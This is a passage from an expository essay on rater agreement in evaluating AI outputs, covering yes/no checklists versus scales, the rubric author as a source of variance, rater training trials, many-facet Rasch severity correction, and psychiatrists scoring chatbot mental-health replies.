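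Twelve language models scored SummEval's news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha between the models was 0.09 when they used ordinary scales, with a method called G-Eval, and 0.48 when they used the yes/no checklist. Among the three largest open models, alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.67. Lee and colleagues also report that the yes/no format doesn't account for all of the gain.

All of these raters are models, but Lee and colleagues also asked three people to apply the relevance checklist to 100 summaries, and their kappa was 0.53. The same people didn't score the summaries without the checklist, so we can't tell whether it changed their agreement. Lee and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.7 for SummEval's original human raters, who used a five-point scale. The two values come from different raters and different kinds of answers, but they don't show that the checklist made people agree more.

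With the checklist, each person also had to answer about 2,000 questions for a sample of 20 summaries, whereas ordinary scoring on four criteria would have meant giving 80 scores.

*Consultation Checklists* (2022) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison with human raters. Its raters checked AI-generated medical notes against a list, marking whether information was present, whether it was correct and how important it was. They agreed much more closely on the number of errors than raters in an earlier study without the checklist. The notes, sample size and number of raters also differed between the studies, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference in agreement.

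More recent studies report human agreement without comparing checklists with an alternative. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), seven people judged whether AI models had completed 600 checklist entries in role-play conversations, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.73. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), three people gave 20 outputs an overall score from 0 to 4 for how well an AI had reconstructed human researchers' decisions. The intraclass correlation was 0.72 for the average of the three people's scores, which implies only about 0.46 for one person's score. Agreement therefore looks higher on the checklist, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to settle much.

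Agreement on checklist answers can also be misleading if the calculation pools all the questions. If raters agree that every reply passes the first of two questions and fails the second, pooled kappa is 1, but every reply gets the same score. Pooled kappa includes agreement about which questions are easier to pass, which doesn't help developers compare replies. For that, they should calculate the reliability of the checklist scores as well as of the individual answers.

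### Criteria written for one prompt

CheckEval uses one checklist for all summaries. TICK, another early method, writes a new checklist from each instruction, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025). Human experts write the criteria for ResearcherBench, a test of AI systems that research and write reports. Its 65 questions average 14 yes/no criteria each, weighted by importance.

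*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used these criteria to grade reports from three AI systems. The graders disagreed on 600 of 2,793 judgements, or 21.5%. They disagreed on 27.9% of judgements for criteria that required critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations, and on 14–15% for criteria about listing things or going into depth.

Both graders were language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the percentages don't measure how often people would disagree. The pattern does resemble the one in HealthBench, where physicians disagreed somewhat more on criteria that called for a value judgement. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords, and warn that the result doesn't show that rewriting the criteria would make scoring more reliable.

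Even with these detailed criteria, Gemini and Claude clearly differed in severity. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini passed the report and Claude failed it; in the other 148, the reverse happened. If the two models had been equally strict, the disagreements would have split about evenly, so roughly half of them are attributable to Gemini's leniency. In an ordinary variance analysis, severity would account for less than 6% of the disagreement, so switching to yes/no questions can make a difference in severity seem to disappear when it is only harder to detect.

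Criteria written for a single prompt can still be unclear. Rao and Callison-Burch also compared a model's grades with a human grader's on 27 criteria for four chemistry questions. On one question, which asked students to find errors in another person's answer, kappa was above 0.76 for six of the seven criteria. For a criterion that gave credit for a partial explanation, kappa was −0.39, and the model tended to give credit where the human had not. The criterion was specific to the question, but graders still had to judge how much explanation counted as "partial".

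### When agreement rises and the scores get worse

There is still a good case for rubrics. Agreement often rises, by 20 percentage points in Jönsson and Balan's study, and a shared rule makes a score depend less on who read the work. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, complain that several critics rely on anecdotes and personal experience, and call for empirical research on the limitations of rubrics.

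But raters can also agree more because the criterion has become narrower. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that a checklist made one small model's scores match human scores less well. In one of its examples, the task was to name the programming language of a piece of code, and a checklist item was whether the response identified the "printf" function as typical of C. Raters could easily agree on that, but a response can name the right language without mentioning printf. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with long texts. If the first half is coherent and the second half is muddled, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer.

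Scores can also bunch at one value. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts rated AI summaries of court judgments from 1 to 5. They agreed exactly between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the criterion, but they gave most summaries the same score. Similarly, nearly every student met one of the chemistry criteria, so kappa was zero even though the model matched the human grader 93% of the time.

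When nearly every item meets all of a rubric's criteria, raters disagree less, but the scores also distinguish less well between items, which is their purpose. The generalisability coefficient can then fall while percentage agreement rises.

### An empathy criterion turned into three questions

Ana, Ben and Chloe, the invented raters from the first example, scored three replies to a worried patient from 1 to 7 for empathy. Suppose that reply 1 is brisk, reply 2 gushes, and reply 3 is warm without overdoing it. The developer, unhappy with the disagreement, replaces the scale with three questions:

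1. Does the reply acknowledge that the patient is worried?
2. Does it avoid blaming or dismissing the patient?
3. Does it invite further questions?

Reply 1 fails the first question and passes the other two. Replies 2 and 3 pass all three. The raters all give the same answers because the questions are easy to check against the text.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 1–7 scale | 3 | 5 | 7 |
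| Ben, 1–7 scale | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe, 1–7 scale | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Every rater, three questions | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Every rater, with a different first question | 3 | 2 | 3 |

On the old scale, pairs of raters gave the same score in only one of nine comparisons. With the three questions, they did in all nine, so Ben's severity and Chloe's dissent no longer affected the scores.

The new scores also put replies 2 and 3 in a tie, although all three raters thought reply 3 was at least two points better. The questions record whether a reply acknowledges the patient's worry, but not how well it does so.

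Chloe's dissent hasn't been resolved, either. She found the brisk reply (reply 1) warmer than the gushing one (reply 2), but reply 2 scores higher on the checklist because the checklist's author chose a question that reply 1 fails. Another author might have asked whether the reply avoids exaggerated sympathy. Reply 2 would fail that question, and the raters would again agree perfectly, but reply 1 would now score higher, as the last row of the table shows. Two checklist authors could therefore disagree just as Ana and Chloe did, and a developer with only one checklist would never see that disagreement.

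### The author as a source of variance

Most studies use one rubric, so any effect of its author looks like a real difference between items. To see how much this could matter, suppose a checklist cuts the item × rater component in the invented variance study from 0.20 to 0.05 and leaves the other components unchanged. Suppose also that the 0.15 drop occurs only because the checklist's author has settled questions that raters had answered differently, and that other authors would have settled them differently. The table gives the generalisability coefficients for four criteria.

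| | Old rubric | Checklist, as a study would report it | Checklist, counting differences between authors as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 4 raters | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

With one rater, the checklist appears to be a great improvement, but the scores are exactly as good a guide as before to what suitable raters and authors in general would say. With four raters, the scores are a worse guide than before, because averaging partly cancels the raters' differing views but not the single author's view, which affects every score in the same way.

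The last column matters only if other authors' views would have been equally legitimate. If a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot follows its policy on how staff should speak to patients, the hospital is entitled to settle the question, and the middle column is the right one. A developer who reports the same scores as a measure of empathy in general should use the last column.

Rubrics for the same task clearly differ, but it is hard to know how large the rubric writer's effect is. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked five language models to write criteria for SummEval's summaries. Depending on the model and the prompt, 20% to 80% of a model's distinct criteria matched a human criterion. Across four datasets, the models applied their own rubrics fairly consistently but agreed much less with one another. Because the models both wrote and applied the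 rubrics, these results don't show how much of the disagreement came from differences between the rubrics.

How the checklist is written also matters. *AutoChecklist* (2026) is a tool with ten ready-made methods for producing and scoring checklists, and it can show their results for one task side by side. The methods differ in the scope of their questions, whether the checklist's author sees a model answer, and whether some questions count more than others. In *Ask, Don’t Judge*, a language model writes the yes/no questions from the task prompt and a model answers them in a separate step, so no person has to choose the questions.

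A rubric's author also decides how much each question counts. CheckEval weights every question equally. In one of its examples, a chatbot's reply scored 0.88 for naturalness because it passed seven questions, including one about avoiding jargon, and failed one about whether each sentence related to the topic. It would have got the same score if it had stayed on topic and used jargon instead.

A checklist's author may also change their own mind about the criteria. According to Siro and colleagues, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people often work out their criteria while looking at a model's outputs, and called this "criteria drift". A checklist may therefore depend partly on which outputs its author read first.

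A developer could measure how much a checklist's author affects the scores by asking several people to write checklists independently, then applying every checklist to the same items. Averaging the scores across checklists would also reduce this effect, just as averaging across raters reduces the effect of individual raters.

### Scoring the same sample again

Developers often improve a rubric by looking at where raters disagreed, revising the wording, and scoring the same items again. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, a study of chatbots that 27 middle-school teachers had set up for their classes. They compared human scores with GPT-5.6 Sol's on 58 exchanges, using four criteria and a scale from 1 to 4. They then revised the rubric and the model's instructions for the criteria with lower agreement and scored the same exchanges again.

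| Criterion | Weighted kappa, before | Weighted kappa, after | Identical scores, before | Identical scores, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the message | 0.903 | 0.903 | 50 of 58 | 50 of 58 |
| Fits the chatbot's purpose | 0.888 | 0.910 | 45 of 58 | 46 of 58 |
| Follows the teacher's rules | 0.759 | 0.833 | 45 of 58 | 47 of 58 |
| Keeps to the persona | 0.604 | 0.832 | 38 of 58 | 49 of 58 |
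| All four | 0.806 | 0.883 | 178 of 232 | 192 of 232 |

The whole improvement was 14 more identical scores, 11 of them for persona. Riahi and colleagues knew which exchanges had caused trouble when they rewrote the rubric, so the new wording may fit those exchanges but do little for others. Chance may also have helped, since the criterion with the worst result in one round is likely to do better in the next. Riahi and colleagues then used the revised rubric on their full dataset without checking agreement on exchanges they hadn't used to revise it.

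The figures also do not measure agreement between people. The revision changed the model's instructions, and may simply have made it score more like these two researchers. The researchers had read the model's scores and reasons for all 232 ratings, which could have pulled their own judgements towards the model's.

*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) has a better design. It used disagreements about research on post-traumatic stress disorder to revise a checklist for judging the quality of published studies, then tested the new version on a set that included studies on other topics. Any improvement on those other topics can't come from fitting the wording to cases the authors had already seen. But the paper still compares language models with a human annotator. To find out whether a new rubric helps people agree with one another, a developer would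 have to give it to raters who had no part in writing it and ask them to score items that nobody had discussed.

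## Rater training and statistical correction for severity

A better rubric changes what raters have to judge. A developer can also calibrate the raters by training them before they start, or an analyst can calibrate their scores afterwards by estimating how strict each rater was and adjusting for it.

Adjusting scores can correct for raters' severity but does little about interactions. Training could in principle reduce both. In one study of language examiners, training made most of them more predictable, but significant differences in severity remained.

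### A calibration session

Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, ran calibration sessions for doctors who examine medical students. In the exam, a student discusses asthma treatment with a patient while an examiner watches. The examiner scores five qualities from 1 to 4 and the whole performance from 1 to 7, so the maximum total is 27. The sessions had five steps:

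1. Beforehand, a panel of 11 senior examiners scored two recorded performances, discussed their reasons and scored them again. The average became the benchmark, and the researchers wrote a short justification for it.
2. Each trainee watched the stronger performance and scored it.
3. The trainee then saw the panel's score and reasons, and did the same with the weaker performance.
4. Groups of three to ten trainees spent ten minutes discussing the differences.
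5. The trainees went on to score new performances of the same task.

Steps 2 to 4 took about 35 minutes and were a short version of frame-of-reference training. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 studies, distinguishes four kinds of rater training. Rater error training teaches people to recognise common mistakes of judgement. Performance dimension training explains what each criterion does and doesn't cover. Frame-of-reference training adds a standard for how good a performance has to be to earn each score. Behavioural observation training helps people notice and remember the relevant details.

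In rater training, it matters whether raters see the panel's score before or after they judge a performance. Thampy and colleagues describe an interview study in which examiners engaged less with a performance if they already knew the panel's score. Some examiners also dismissed that score when they found the panel's reasons unconvincing.

The three invented raters show why some disagreements are easier to train away than others. Suppose a panel gives the three replies to the worried patient 3, 5 and 7 for empathy. Ben gave them 2, 4 and 6, a point low each time, and almost any examples would show him that. Chloe gave them 5, 3 and 7. If the trainer had used only reply 3, she would have matched the panel and seen no reason to change. She needs to see a brisk reply or a gushing one, then work out a rule that applies to other replies of that kind. Training can address an interaction only if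 the examples include the kind of item that causes it.

The panel may not agree either. For a borderline performance that Yeates and colleagues later used as a test, the panel's scores ranged from 10 to 21, with a final score of 15. Someone who trains raters towards that average settles a disagreement for them, much as someone writing a checklist does. *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for medical teachers, points out that an examiner's personal criteria may be helpful. An expert in patient-centred interviewing may give it more weight than colleagues do, with good reason.

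### What training changes

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 raters of essays from an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. The raters, half of whom were experienced, all scored overlapping sets from a pool of 60 essays before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, the two groups were closer and most raters were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity.

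The analysis predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the scale. It counts a rater as inconsistent if the actual scores are far from the predictions, which can happen because the rater is careless or because the rater has firm and unusual views about particular essays. The improvement in consistency therefore suggests that interactions and momentary noise, taken together, had shrunk. It is not evidence about severity, because the predictions already allow for it. Practice may also have helped, since the comparison was between the same raters before and after training.

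Other researchers of language exams have found differences in severity between raters to be just as persistent. Eckes cites Lumley and McNamara (1995) and Barrett (2001), who found differences that remained after training, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues (1998), who found differences that lasted three years.

Research on workplace ratings has concentrated on accuracy, which usually means closeness to experts' scores. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) is a meta-analysis that compares the four kinds of training on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated it in *Rater training revisited*, with more than four times as many studies. They conclude that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, but by different amounts on different measures. Borman's differential accuracy was among the measures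 that improved most.

Borman's measure correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores across the people rated, separately for each criterion. A correlation ignores any constant shift in scores, so uniform harshness doesn't lower it. An improvement must therefore mean that raters moved closer to the experts about who did well on each criterion, as they would if their interactions or noise had shrunk.

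That agrees with Cushing Weigle's result, and both suggest that training may reduce interactions more than it reduces differences in severity. But an accuracy score depends heavily on how accuracy is defined. Cronbach proposed splitting a rater's inaccuracy into components, and *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* reports that these components often obscure the underlying pattern.

Randomised trials with clinical examiners are less encouraging. Yeates and colleagues assigned 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools to the benchmarking session or to a control group that scored the test videos first. The videos showed a borderline performance, which the panel had failed, and a good one.

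| Outcome | After benchmarking | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the average score, in points | 3.02 | 2.51 |
| Failed the borderline student, as the panel did | 37% | 21% |
| Passed the good student, as the panel did | 89% | 94% |

The benchmarking session had no significant effect on the main outcome, the distance from the average. This measure mixes severity, interactions and noise, and two videos per examiner aren't enough to separate them. However, benchmarking made examiners significantly more likely to fail the borderline student. The difference for the good student wasn't significant.

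Yeates and colleagues see the result for the borderline student as a useful gain near the pass mark, where decisions matter most. It is a gain in accuracy if the panel was right, but the session may also have made examiners a little harsher, since they failed both students more often. Examiners who had the session also agreed less about the borderline student. Based on the published percentages, two randomly chosen examiners would disagree 47% of the time about whether that student should pass, compared with 34% without the session. Most examiners in the control group had agreed with one another and disagreed with the panel.

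Outlying examiners who had the session also scored the borderline performance closer to the average, with a median distance of 3.02 points compared with 4.70 in the control group. This difference probably overstates the session's effect. Examiners were classed as outliers if their score for the first video they watched was far from the average. In the control group, that video was one of the two test videos, so the score that made someone an outlier also counted in the result. The benchmarked examiners had watched the benchmark videos first, so theirs did not. An examiner picked out for one unusual score will usually be closer to the average on the next video, with or without training.

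Other trials have had mixed results. In Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, 47 surgeons scored trainees on suturing and knot-tying, and frame-of-reference training had no significant effect. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, gave physical therapists two 90-minute online sessions. The trained group agreed better with the correct scores than a control group that had studied only the rubric, and still did at follow-up. Thampy and colleagues add that raters who were already accurate didn't benefit. Yeates and colleagues cite a trial by Cook and colleagues that found no significant effect, and one by Kogan and colleagues in which six hours of training over three months moderately reduced the differences between assessors.

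In the studies that Thampy and colleagues reviewed, longer training was not consistently more effective. In one study, a one-hour session was enough for most examiners to get close to a target score. In another, examiners who had attended a three-hour workshop gave scores that varied more than those of untrained examiners.

Trained examiners give lower marks, a side effect that appears repeatedly in the review. If everyone becomes harsher by the same amount, the differences between raters stay the same, but scores from before and after the training are no longer comparable. If only some raters are trained, the training creates differences in severity. For example, if training lowers scores by 0.4 points and half the pool has had it, that alone adds 0.04 to the severity component, almost doubling the 0.05 in the invented variance study. A company could cause this unintentionally by training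 new recruits but not its existing raters.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The alternative is to leave the raters as they are and correct their scores. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989 for exams with human markers. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, rewritten with the subscripts from the variance model, it is

log(P<sub>irck</sub> / P<sub>irc(k−1)</sub>) = θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>c</sub> − ρ<sub>r</sub> − τ<sub>rk</sub>

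The left-hand side is the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores against the lower, such as a 5 against a 4. P<sub>irck</sub> is the probability that rater r gives item i the score k on criterion c. The log-odds is 0 when the two scores are equally likely, and 1 when the higher score is 2.7 times as likely as the lower one.

The right-hand side has four parameters:

- θ<sub>i</sub> is the quality of the item. The correction exists to estimate this number.
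- δ<sub>c</sub> is the difficulty of the criterion. It is high if items seldom score well on it.
- ρ<sub>r</sub> is the rater's severity, with higher values for harsher raters.
- τ<sub>rk</sub> is a threshold. It shows how reluctant this rater is to move from score k−1 to score k, over and above general severity.

Suppose δ<sub>c</sub> is 0.2, the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0.3 for both Ana and Ben, Ana's severity is 0 and Ben's is 1. The table shows how often each would give a 5 when the choice is between a 4 and a 5.

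| | Reply of middling quality (θ = 1.5) | Good reply (θ = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | log-odds 1.0, or 73% | log-odds 3.0, or 95% |
| Ben | log-odds 0.0, or 50% | log-odds 2.0, or 88% |

Ben's severity lowers the log-odds by 1 for both replies, and would do the same for any other reply, criterion or pair of neighbouring scores. The drop in percentage points is smaller for the good reply because Ana's figure is already close to 100%. This is an advantage over subtracting each rater's mean, which assumes that a harsh rater takes off the same number of points everywhere, even at the top of the scale.

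The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. If a rater's thresholds are far apart, the middle scores cover a wide range of quality and the rater rarely gives extreme ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this centrality and measure it by the standard deviation of the rater's thresholds. An analysis of variance would count such habits as interaction, as it did for Dan, the invented rater who spread his scores more widely than Ana. The Rasch model can therefore describe a small part of what the variance studies count as interaction.

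In a crossed design, correcting for severity leaves the items in the same order as their raw totals. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, explains that in a Rasch model the total score contains all the information about a person's ability. The same holds for items. If every item has the same raters and criteria, a higher total always means a higher estimate of θ, even when the raters have different thresholds. To change the order, the analyst needs a model that lets some raters count for more than others.

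### When raters see different items

Correcting for severity helps most when raters score different items, as the AI interviewer's reviewers did. Few other changes to a rating project improve reliability so much for so little effort. In the invented comparison of systems, where each system had its own rater, removing differences in strictness raised the generalisability coefficient from 0.35 to 0.62.

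Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, studied an exam in which different groups of examiners saw different students. Adjusting for the groups' standards changed the pass/fail result for up to 16% of students, depending on the pass mark.

To adjust for severity, the analyst has to tell a harsh rater from one who was given worse replies. If Ana and Ben never score the same reply, and nothing else connects them, Ben's low average could have either cause. The usual solution is to have them both score some of the same replies. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, filmed volunteer students so that examiners at different sites could score the same performances and the researchers could put the sites on one scale. The overlap can also be indirect. If Ana and Chloe score some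 of the same replies, and Chloe and Ben score some others, the statistical model can compare Ana with Ben.

An analyst estimates the gap in strictness between two raters by averaging the difference in their scores over the replies they both rated. The number of shared replies needed depends on the interactions. In the invented variance study, where scores are averaged over four criteria, the difference between two raters due to strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. Interactions and noise add a further difference on each shared reply, with a standard deviation of 0.72.

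| Shared replies | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

Large interactions make even severity hard to correct. With two shared replies, the estimate of Ben's severity would typically be wrong by more than the gap it is meant to correct, so subtracting it from his scores would on average make them worse. With five, correction helps only slightly, and with 50 it removes most of the gap. An analyst can reduce the risk of making scores worse by shrinking uncertain estimates towards zero, but this also weakens the correction.

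The shared replies also have to resemble the replies whose scores need correcting. If Ben is harsh about long replies and fair about short ones, a shared set of short replies won't reveal his harshness.

### Adding interactions to the model

A rater who is strict about one criterion and easy-going about another needs an extra term, β<sub>rc</sub>. A rater who takes against particular items needs another, η<sub>ri</sub>:

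log(P<sub>irck</sub> / P<sub>irc(k−1)</sub>) = θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>c</sub> − ρ<sub>r</sub> − β<sub>rc</sub> − η<sub>ri</sub> − τ<sub>rk</sub>

The first addition is manageable because 15 raters and four criteria make only 60 combinations, and the estimate for each one draws on every item the rater has scored. It is often worth making. For the stricter reviewer of the AI interviewer, a single severity figure would have undercorrected the latency scores and overcorrected the conversation structure scores.

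When only one rater has scored a reply, the rater × item term η<sub>ri</sub> cannot be separated from the reply's quality θ<sub>i</sub>. Suppose only Ana has scored a reply, and her scores are all rather high. The reply may be better than average, which would raise θ<sub>i</sub>, or Ana may particularly like it, which would lower η<sub>ri</sub>. The equation contains only the difference between the two, so adding 1 to both changes nothing observable. Other data about Ana cannot resolve this, because η<sub>ri</sub> is specific to this reply.

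A second rater helps only a little. If Chloe scores the same reply lower, after allowing for her severity, the analyst knows that the two raters see it differently but not which of them is unusual. The analyst also has only four scores from each rater to go on, one per criterion. In a large project with thousands of replies, the model would need thousands of these terms, each estimated from almost no data.

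In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) avoid this by estimating how much each rater's severity varies instead of estimating every reaction. They assume that a rater's reactions to particular items follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and they estimate one variance for each rater, so 15 raters need 15 variances. A large variance for Chloe would show that her severity changes a lot from reply to reply. It would also reduce her influence on the estimates of quality, since her scores would carry less information about θ.

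Giving Chloe's scores less weight is sensible if she is erratic. But if her scores reflect the views of a large minority of patients, it gives those views less weight too. The model can't distinguish the two cases, because in both her scores differ from what the other raters' scores predict.

Mignemi and colleagues also let a score depend on the item the rater saw just before, and let a rater's ability to tell good from bad change over a session through learning or fatigue. A reply may get a lower score because it follows an excellent one. An ordinary analysis would record this as an interaction between the rater and the reply, although it would have disappeared if the rater had seen the replies in a different order. Randomising the order for each rater is simpler and spreads the effect over all the items.

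An interaction estimate can be useful to a trainer even when it is too uncertain to justify changing a score. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* describes a training programme whose participants rated crews. The analysis identified several trainees whose scores for specific crews didn't fit their other ratings. The trainer could show them those scores and ask for their reasons, which might reveal a misunderstanding or something missing from the rubric.

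In a crossed design, even perfect knowledge of the interactions would not change an item's average rating. Each rater's interaction with an item is a deviation from what all the raters together think of it, so the deviations for any one item add up to zero. Subtracting them would make the raters appear to agree completely, but the average would still depend on who was on the panel. To correct for severity, an analyst can use Ben's ratings of other items to learn what his 4 means, but there is no comparable source of information about how someone outside the panel would have reacted to this reply.

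### Correcting OpenAI's summarisation scores

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters in OpenAI's summarisation data. The ratings cover summaries from 19 "systems", which include human writers and a method that copies an article's first three sentences. Two or more raters scored 371 of the summaries, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence.

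Most raters had severity estimates near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale for many systems, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out this rater for a closer look. Flagging such raters is a good use of the model because a project manager can act on the flags even if nobody corrects the scores.

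The correction changed the ranking of the systems. T5, a large model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average of the AI models, followed by a model trained on summaries of news articles and one that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems look strong in the raw scores only because their raters were lenient.

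Severity may not explain the whole change. Most raters who read an article scored all 19 summaries of it, and in those cases the comparison between systems was already fair. Part of the change also appeared without any correction for raters. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a second Rasch-type model with no rater parameters, the larger human-feedback model still moved up to second place.

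Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit a separate model for each of the 19 systems, because they couldn't estimate a version that included the system as a facet. A Rasch model has no natural zero, so the analyst has to choose one, for example by making the raters' severities average zero. If that is done separately for each system, and one system happened to have harsher raters than another, the correction won't remove that system's disadvantage. Corrected scores for two systems therefore aren't strictly comparable unless their models are linked to a common zero. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of scoring model can change which system ranks first, but it doesn't establish which ranking is right.

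The same raters' severity also varied from system to system. Some of that variation could be real, as when the emoji raters in Sadab and Sakhawat's study favoured models that used more emojis. Some could come from having few ratings per rater and system, or from the separate zeros.

If the variation is genuine, one severity figure per rater isn't enough. Suppose Ben scores one system's replies a full point too low and another's correctly, and rates equal numbers of both. His average severity is half a point. Adding half a point to all his scores leaves the first system half a point too low and the second half a point too high, so the gap between them is still off by a full point.

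If every rater scores every system, estimating Ben's severity separately for each system wouldn't correct the ranking either. His dislike of the first system is a deviation from the panel's average, and subtracting each rater's deviation leaves the systems' averages unchanged, but a larger panel would help.

### Small severity and the case for calibration

Severity may account for little of the variance because the raters have already been calibrated. A small severity effect, such as the 2% found among the physicians in HealthBench, therefore doesn't show that calibration is a waste of money.

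Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research in which large rater effects were uncommon among the people who mark major educational tests. Testing companies train these markers thoroughly and check them against a shared rubric, and many have marked exams for years. AI developers often recruit raters through crowdsourcing sites or hire specialists for short projects. Small differences in severity among career markers are not evidence that the differences would be small among these raters, or that career markers would stay aligned if the training stopped.

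A variance study can describe trained raters accurately and still be a poor guide to how untrained raters would behave. In the invented study, when each reply goes to a different rater, removing all differences in strictness would raise the generalisability coefficient only from 0.46 to 0.51. A manager who used this result to predict the behaviour of untrained raters might drop the training to save money. But suppose the severity component would have been 0.20 without training, instead of 0.05. The coefficient would then fall to 0.38 once untrained raters replaced the present ones. If training had also kept the item × rater component at 0.20 instead of 0.30, the coefficient would fall to 0.33.

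Small differences in severity between raters may have causes other than training. Career markers differ from temporary workers in experience and motivation as well as training, and companies may have stopped employing markers whose standards never matched the others'. Concrete yes-or-no criteria could also keep severity differences small without any training. The evidence that short training sessions bring raters' standards closer together is weak, and Cushing Weigle's raters and OpenAI's raters still differed in severity after training.

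The large trial by Yeates and colleagues found no overall effect, but it tested only whether 35 more minutes of training helped. All of its examiners had already trained for or worked in such exams, and the control group had the same written guidance and introductory video as everyone else. The trial therefore doesn't show how training would affect people who had never had any.

Large differences in severity are an equally poor reason to train raters. If every rater scores every item and only the ranking matters, severity does no harm. If raters see different items but share enough of them, statistical correction costs less than a workshop and is more certain to work. The best reason for training may be that it can change how raters react to particular items, which statistical correction can't do, even though in the variance studies those reactions seem to be an argument against training.

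A developer could test whether training reduces differences in severity, interactions or noise by randomly assigning raters to training or no training, having both groups score the same new items twice on different days, and comparing the variance components. This would take many raters. Yeates and colleagues calculated that they needed 64 examiners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in the differences between examiners. Most AI rating panels are far smaller, so a developer who trains five raters and sees no improvement learns very little about whether the training works.

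## Interviews and repeat ratings: why raters differ on particular items

A variance study can measure how differently two raters react to the same reply, but it can't explain why. The explanation affects what a developer should do. If Chloe misread a reply, her score is a mistake, and averaging it with other people's scores is sensible. If she has a defensible idea of empathy that Ana doesn't share, averaging removes a difference the developer may want to know about. Researchers have looked for explanations by interviewing raters and by comparing the scores one rater gives the same item at different times.

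### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, collected scores and interviews. They wrote messages to a chatbot from imaginary people with mild, moderate or severe mental health problems. These people varied in how openly they described their problems. For example, one heavy drinker only hints at a change in his after-work routine, while another admits he is drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 responses.

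Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, using a rubric that described every score. They had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. They didn't know which model had written which response.

The table shows the psychiatrists' average scores, with two measures of their agreement. The intraclass correlation is the absolute-agreement version for a single rater.

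| Criterion | A | B | C | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
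| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

By a common rule of thumb, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, and all eight are well below that.

Disagreement was high on some of the most dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured it by the average distance of the three scores from their mean. This distance was 0.598 points for responses to suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest of the ten categories. Hallucinations were slightly higher than suicidal thoughts, at 0.602, although Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement. The size of the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256.

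### Strict about boundaries, lenient about harm

Averaged over all the criteria, Psychiatrist C was the strictest of the three and A the most lenient. But on both harm criteria, C was the most lenient and B the strictest.

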